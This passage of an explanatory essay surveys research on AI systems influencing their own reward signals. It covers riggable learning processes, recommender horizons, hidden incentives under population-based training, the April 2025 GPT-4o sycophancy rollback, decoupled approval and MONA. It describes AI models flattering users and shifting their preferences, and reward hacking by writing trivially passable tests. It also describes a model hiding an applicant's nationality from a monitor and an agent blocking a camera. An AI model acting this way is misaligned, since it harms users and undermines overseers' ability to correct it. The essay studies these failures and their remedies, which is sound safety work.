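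A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not alter it. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the average reward function that it can expect to learn. At the start of the interaction, this average is

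$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

and the policy must make no difference from any later point either. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The child gets 10 points if the answer is banker, which is the easier career to succeed in, and 1 point if it is doctor.

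| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It may change the answer, but the odds stay even | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the answer | Riggable |

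In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. This remains the best choice even if asking her loses a point under both reward functions, since $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father would be better because it avoids that loss.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Whatever it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that its reward will depend on white winning, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by switching, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

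A reward model retrained on Bob's judgement is riggable, because the reward function it learns depends on whether he is exposed or left alone. A frozen reward model is uninfluenceable, because the developer settled it before the policy acted. Freezing protects the reward function but not the person, since Derek's assistant turned him into an unhappy poet even though its reward was uninfluenceable.

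Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Retraining is one such modification, so a developer who wants to be able to correct the reward model has to accept some risk that the system will influence the corrections.

One proposal is for an agent to learn the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. This was tested in a small grid where the agent can walk to a parent, to some money (for a banker) or to a stethoscope (for a doctor). When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary agent avoided asking either of them, so its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers. It collected the money, which scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. The agent with the counterfactual reward went straight to the stethoscope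 and scored 0.9.

A developer could approximate this by retraining only on feedback from people who have never used the system. Their judgements would stay independent of its behaviour as long as the system's users did not influence them. But people who have never used a therapy chatbot, for example, cannot report what a year of using it is like, which may be what the developer most needs to know.

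### Shorter horizons

A simpler precaution is to give the policy a horizon of one step, so that it doesn't look ahead. This rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive to give up reward now in order to change the user and earn more later. But it also makes the policy ignore harms that appear later, as Carroll and colleagues show with the clickbait example.

Suppose a new user scores clickbait at 3 and ordinary news at 2, but seeing clickbait once lowers all her later scores by two points. A recommender that considers only the next item serves clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead compares $3 + 1 = 4$ for starting with clickbait with $2 + 3 = 5$ for starting with news and serving clickbait afterwards. It therefore serves news, and if it makes a fresh two-step plan before every item, it never gets to the clickbait. In this case the shortest horizon causes the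 influence and a longer one removes it. (Carroll and colleagues' formal definition compares cognitive states only up to the start of the last step. At horizon 1 it has to include the state after that step, or no policy could count as influencing anyone.)

Retraining on comparisons would not help the myopic recommender, because the disillusioned user still prefers clickbait to news by one point. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could replace clickbait with something worse, such as addicting users, which takes more steps and pays off over a longer period. This case is hypothetical, and they say it is an open question whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

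It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Many recommenders predict a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching in this session, and then show the item with the highest prediction. This looks myopic because the system chooses one item at a time and makes no plan. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining turns it into something close to long-horizon reinforcement learning. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted long-term result of showing item $a$ in situation $s$. The developer repeats two steps:

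1. Deploy the policy that picks the item with the highest $\hat Q(s,a)$, and record what happens.
2. Retrain $\hat Q$ on the long-term results that this policy obtained.

Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, alternates between estimating how well a policy does in the long run and choosing the best action by those estimates. The retraining loop does the same. If the estimates are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that is best over the whole period the measure covers.

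In the earlier flattery example, this could happen after a single round of retraining. A plain reply scored 5 on average and a flattering one 3, but plain replies after flattery scored 8. Suppose the first chatbot nearly always gives plain replies but occasionally flatters at random, and the developer trains $\hat Q$ to predict a user's total rating over ten replies. Conversations that open with a plain reply average about 50 points, and those that open with flattery average about $3 + 9 \times 8 = 75$. A retrained chatbot that picks the opening with the highest prediction will therefore choose flattery.

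Carroll and colleagues caution that good estimates of long-term results are hard to get, that users and content change for other reasons while the loop runs, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder items to add variety. Nobody has yet measured how much these factors weaken the effect. The argument also depends on the period the measure covers. If it covers only one session, nothing in the loop favours influence whose results appear the next month.

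### Selection without foresight

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that should ignore the future do so. They call an incentive for a behaviour *hidden* from a learner if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance but training does not lead the learner to adopt it. Changing the training procedure can *reveal* the incentive, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

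One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but a full point less at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, although always cooperating would earn it more in the long run. Cooperating is equivalent here to converting Bob, since the agent accepts a loss now for a more favourable situation later, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

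Agents trained in the ordinary way on immediate reward passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent's own training still used only immediate reward, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate.

This happened even when the replacement took place after every step, so a longer evaluation period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to be in the better situation and to score well. They found support for this in Q-learning, a simple algorithm, which they set to ignore future rewards and ran without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

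The same correlation can arise when a company compares two chatbots on separate groups of users. Suppose one version always gives plain replies and the other flatters each user once and then gives plain replies. Over ten replies, the first averages 5 points per reply and the second 7.5, because the second's later ratings come from users it has already flattered. The company would choose the flattering version even if both versions had been trained to optimise only the next reply.

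Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, would fit this case. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. For the chatbots, this would mean switching users between versions from one reply to the next. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

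In a simulated news service, showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers scored the recommenders on how accurately they predicted clicks. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training improved the predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and moved the audience more quickly towards a single type of user. When accuracy was below 60 per cent, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training.

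Krueger and colleagues designed their simulated users to be changeable, so the simulation shows only that selection can increase how much users change. They also used much stronger selection than a company probably would. They ran 20 recommenders at once and made replacements every ten steps, whereas a company may compare a few versions several times a year. In their simple tests, agents failed more often when populations were larger and replacement was more frequent.

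### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a change to its use of user feedback seems to have gone wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

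OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the sycophantic update. Results on the standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. They therefore relied partly on the same kind of information as the new reward signal, which made them poorly suited to revealing a fault in it.

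The case shows that users' reactions can shape the reward in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. It also involves selection, since OpenAI released a version partly because users had rated it well. But it doesn't show that the model planned to influence anyone, or that users changed. People who had always enjoyed agreement would have given the same ratings, so the diagram with fixed preferences is enough to explain what happened. The loop would be complete only if users influenced by the sycophantic model then gave feedback for a later one. OpenAI reports no evidence of this, and it withdrew the model quickly, leaving little time for it to happen. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

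In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that this change lengthens the horizon over which the system effectively optimises. That should help if users eventually tire of sycophancy, as with clickbait, but would make the problem worse if sycophancy keeps users more generous, as in the flattery example. In the ratings of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users who had adopted a false belief tended to be satisfied, which is a reason for caution.

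### Asking about a different action

Several methods let the developer collect new feedback but change how the policy learns from it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from approval, a supervisor's judgement of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The policy can then pick the action with the highest approval at each step. It still has an incentive to tamper if taking an action can alter the approval that action receives.

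Decoupled approval breaks this link. At each step the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out. It also draws a second action $k$ independently from the same policy and asks the supervisor about that one. The feedback on $k$ then makes $k$ more or less likely in future. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval, and suppose that the situation $s'$ produced by $a$ shifts every answer by the same amount, $c_{s'}$. The expected update to the policy $\pi$ is then

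$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The shift separates into its own term because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The last factor is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to one and any changes in them must cancel out. Tampering therefore does not affect the average update.

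Suppose a user would rate a plain reply 4 and a flattering one 2, but being flattered raises her next rating by five points. If a chatbot asks about the reply it has just given, she rates the flattering reply 7 and the plain one 4, so the chatbot learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, flattery is equally likely to precede a question about either kind of reply, so it raises both average ratings equally and the plain reply stays two points ahead.

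Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed their task well. The approval came from a program that gave accurate judgements, so the experiment did not test whether human supervisors could judge as accurately.

The proof requires influence to shift all answers equally, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not. Bob's conversion does not either, because it reverses his preferences. If the system exposes him in a share $p$ of steps and asks about independently drawn actions, influenced Bob gives a share $p$ of the answers. Exposure then gets the higher average approval once $p$ is above about 35 per cent, as it did with the reward model that could not tell the two Bobs apart. A policy that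 starts below this level learns to leave him alone, and one that starts above it learns to expose him more. Decoupling still helps, because if the system asked Bob only about the action it had just taken, he would rate exposure highly every time it exposed him.

Decoupling does not remove the influence that comes from asking for feedback on a chatbot's reply, because the annotator has to read the reply to judge it. If the reply cites an invented study, she may believe it whether or not the chatbot has also sent the reply to a patient.

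### Foresight that comes only from approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took a different approach at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the policy to maximise only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t, a_t) = r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

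$r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, which must be a prediction made without observing what the action led to. In the clickbait example, an overseer who expects disillusionment can subtract two points from clickbait, so that it scores 1 and news scores 2. MONA can avoid a mistake that short horizons alone would cause, if the overseer foresees it.

The method cuts the path from an action through later situations to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a direct incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has a direct incentive to control only the current state and reward. A MONA policy would gain nothing from changing next month's reward model by converting Bob.

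Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In one, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received reward first for correct tests, however little they covered, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Over ten runs, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other two settings, ordinary training led a model to encode a loan applicant's nationality to hide it from a monitor, and led a simple agent to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both. None of the settings included a person whose views could change.

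Within a single step, a policy trained with MONA can still gain by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy in individual replies. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, because they consider the risks from those systems limited. If a company trained several versions with MONA and kept the one whose users were most satisfied after a month, this selection could bring back the long-term incentives that the training leaves out.

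Retraining the overseer's estimates has a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes, even though the policy still optimises one step at a time. We would expect this from Carroll and colleagues' argument about long-term measures. In the flattery example, an overseer's model trained on later ratings would credit an opening compliment with the 27 extra points that follow it. But if the clinic's director never updates her estimates using what happened to patients, she cannot find out that replies she approved of have left some of them dependent on the chatbot.
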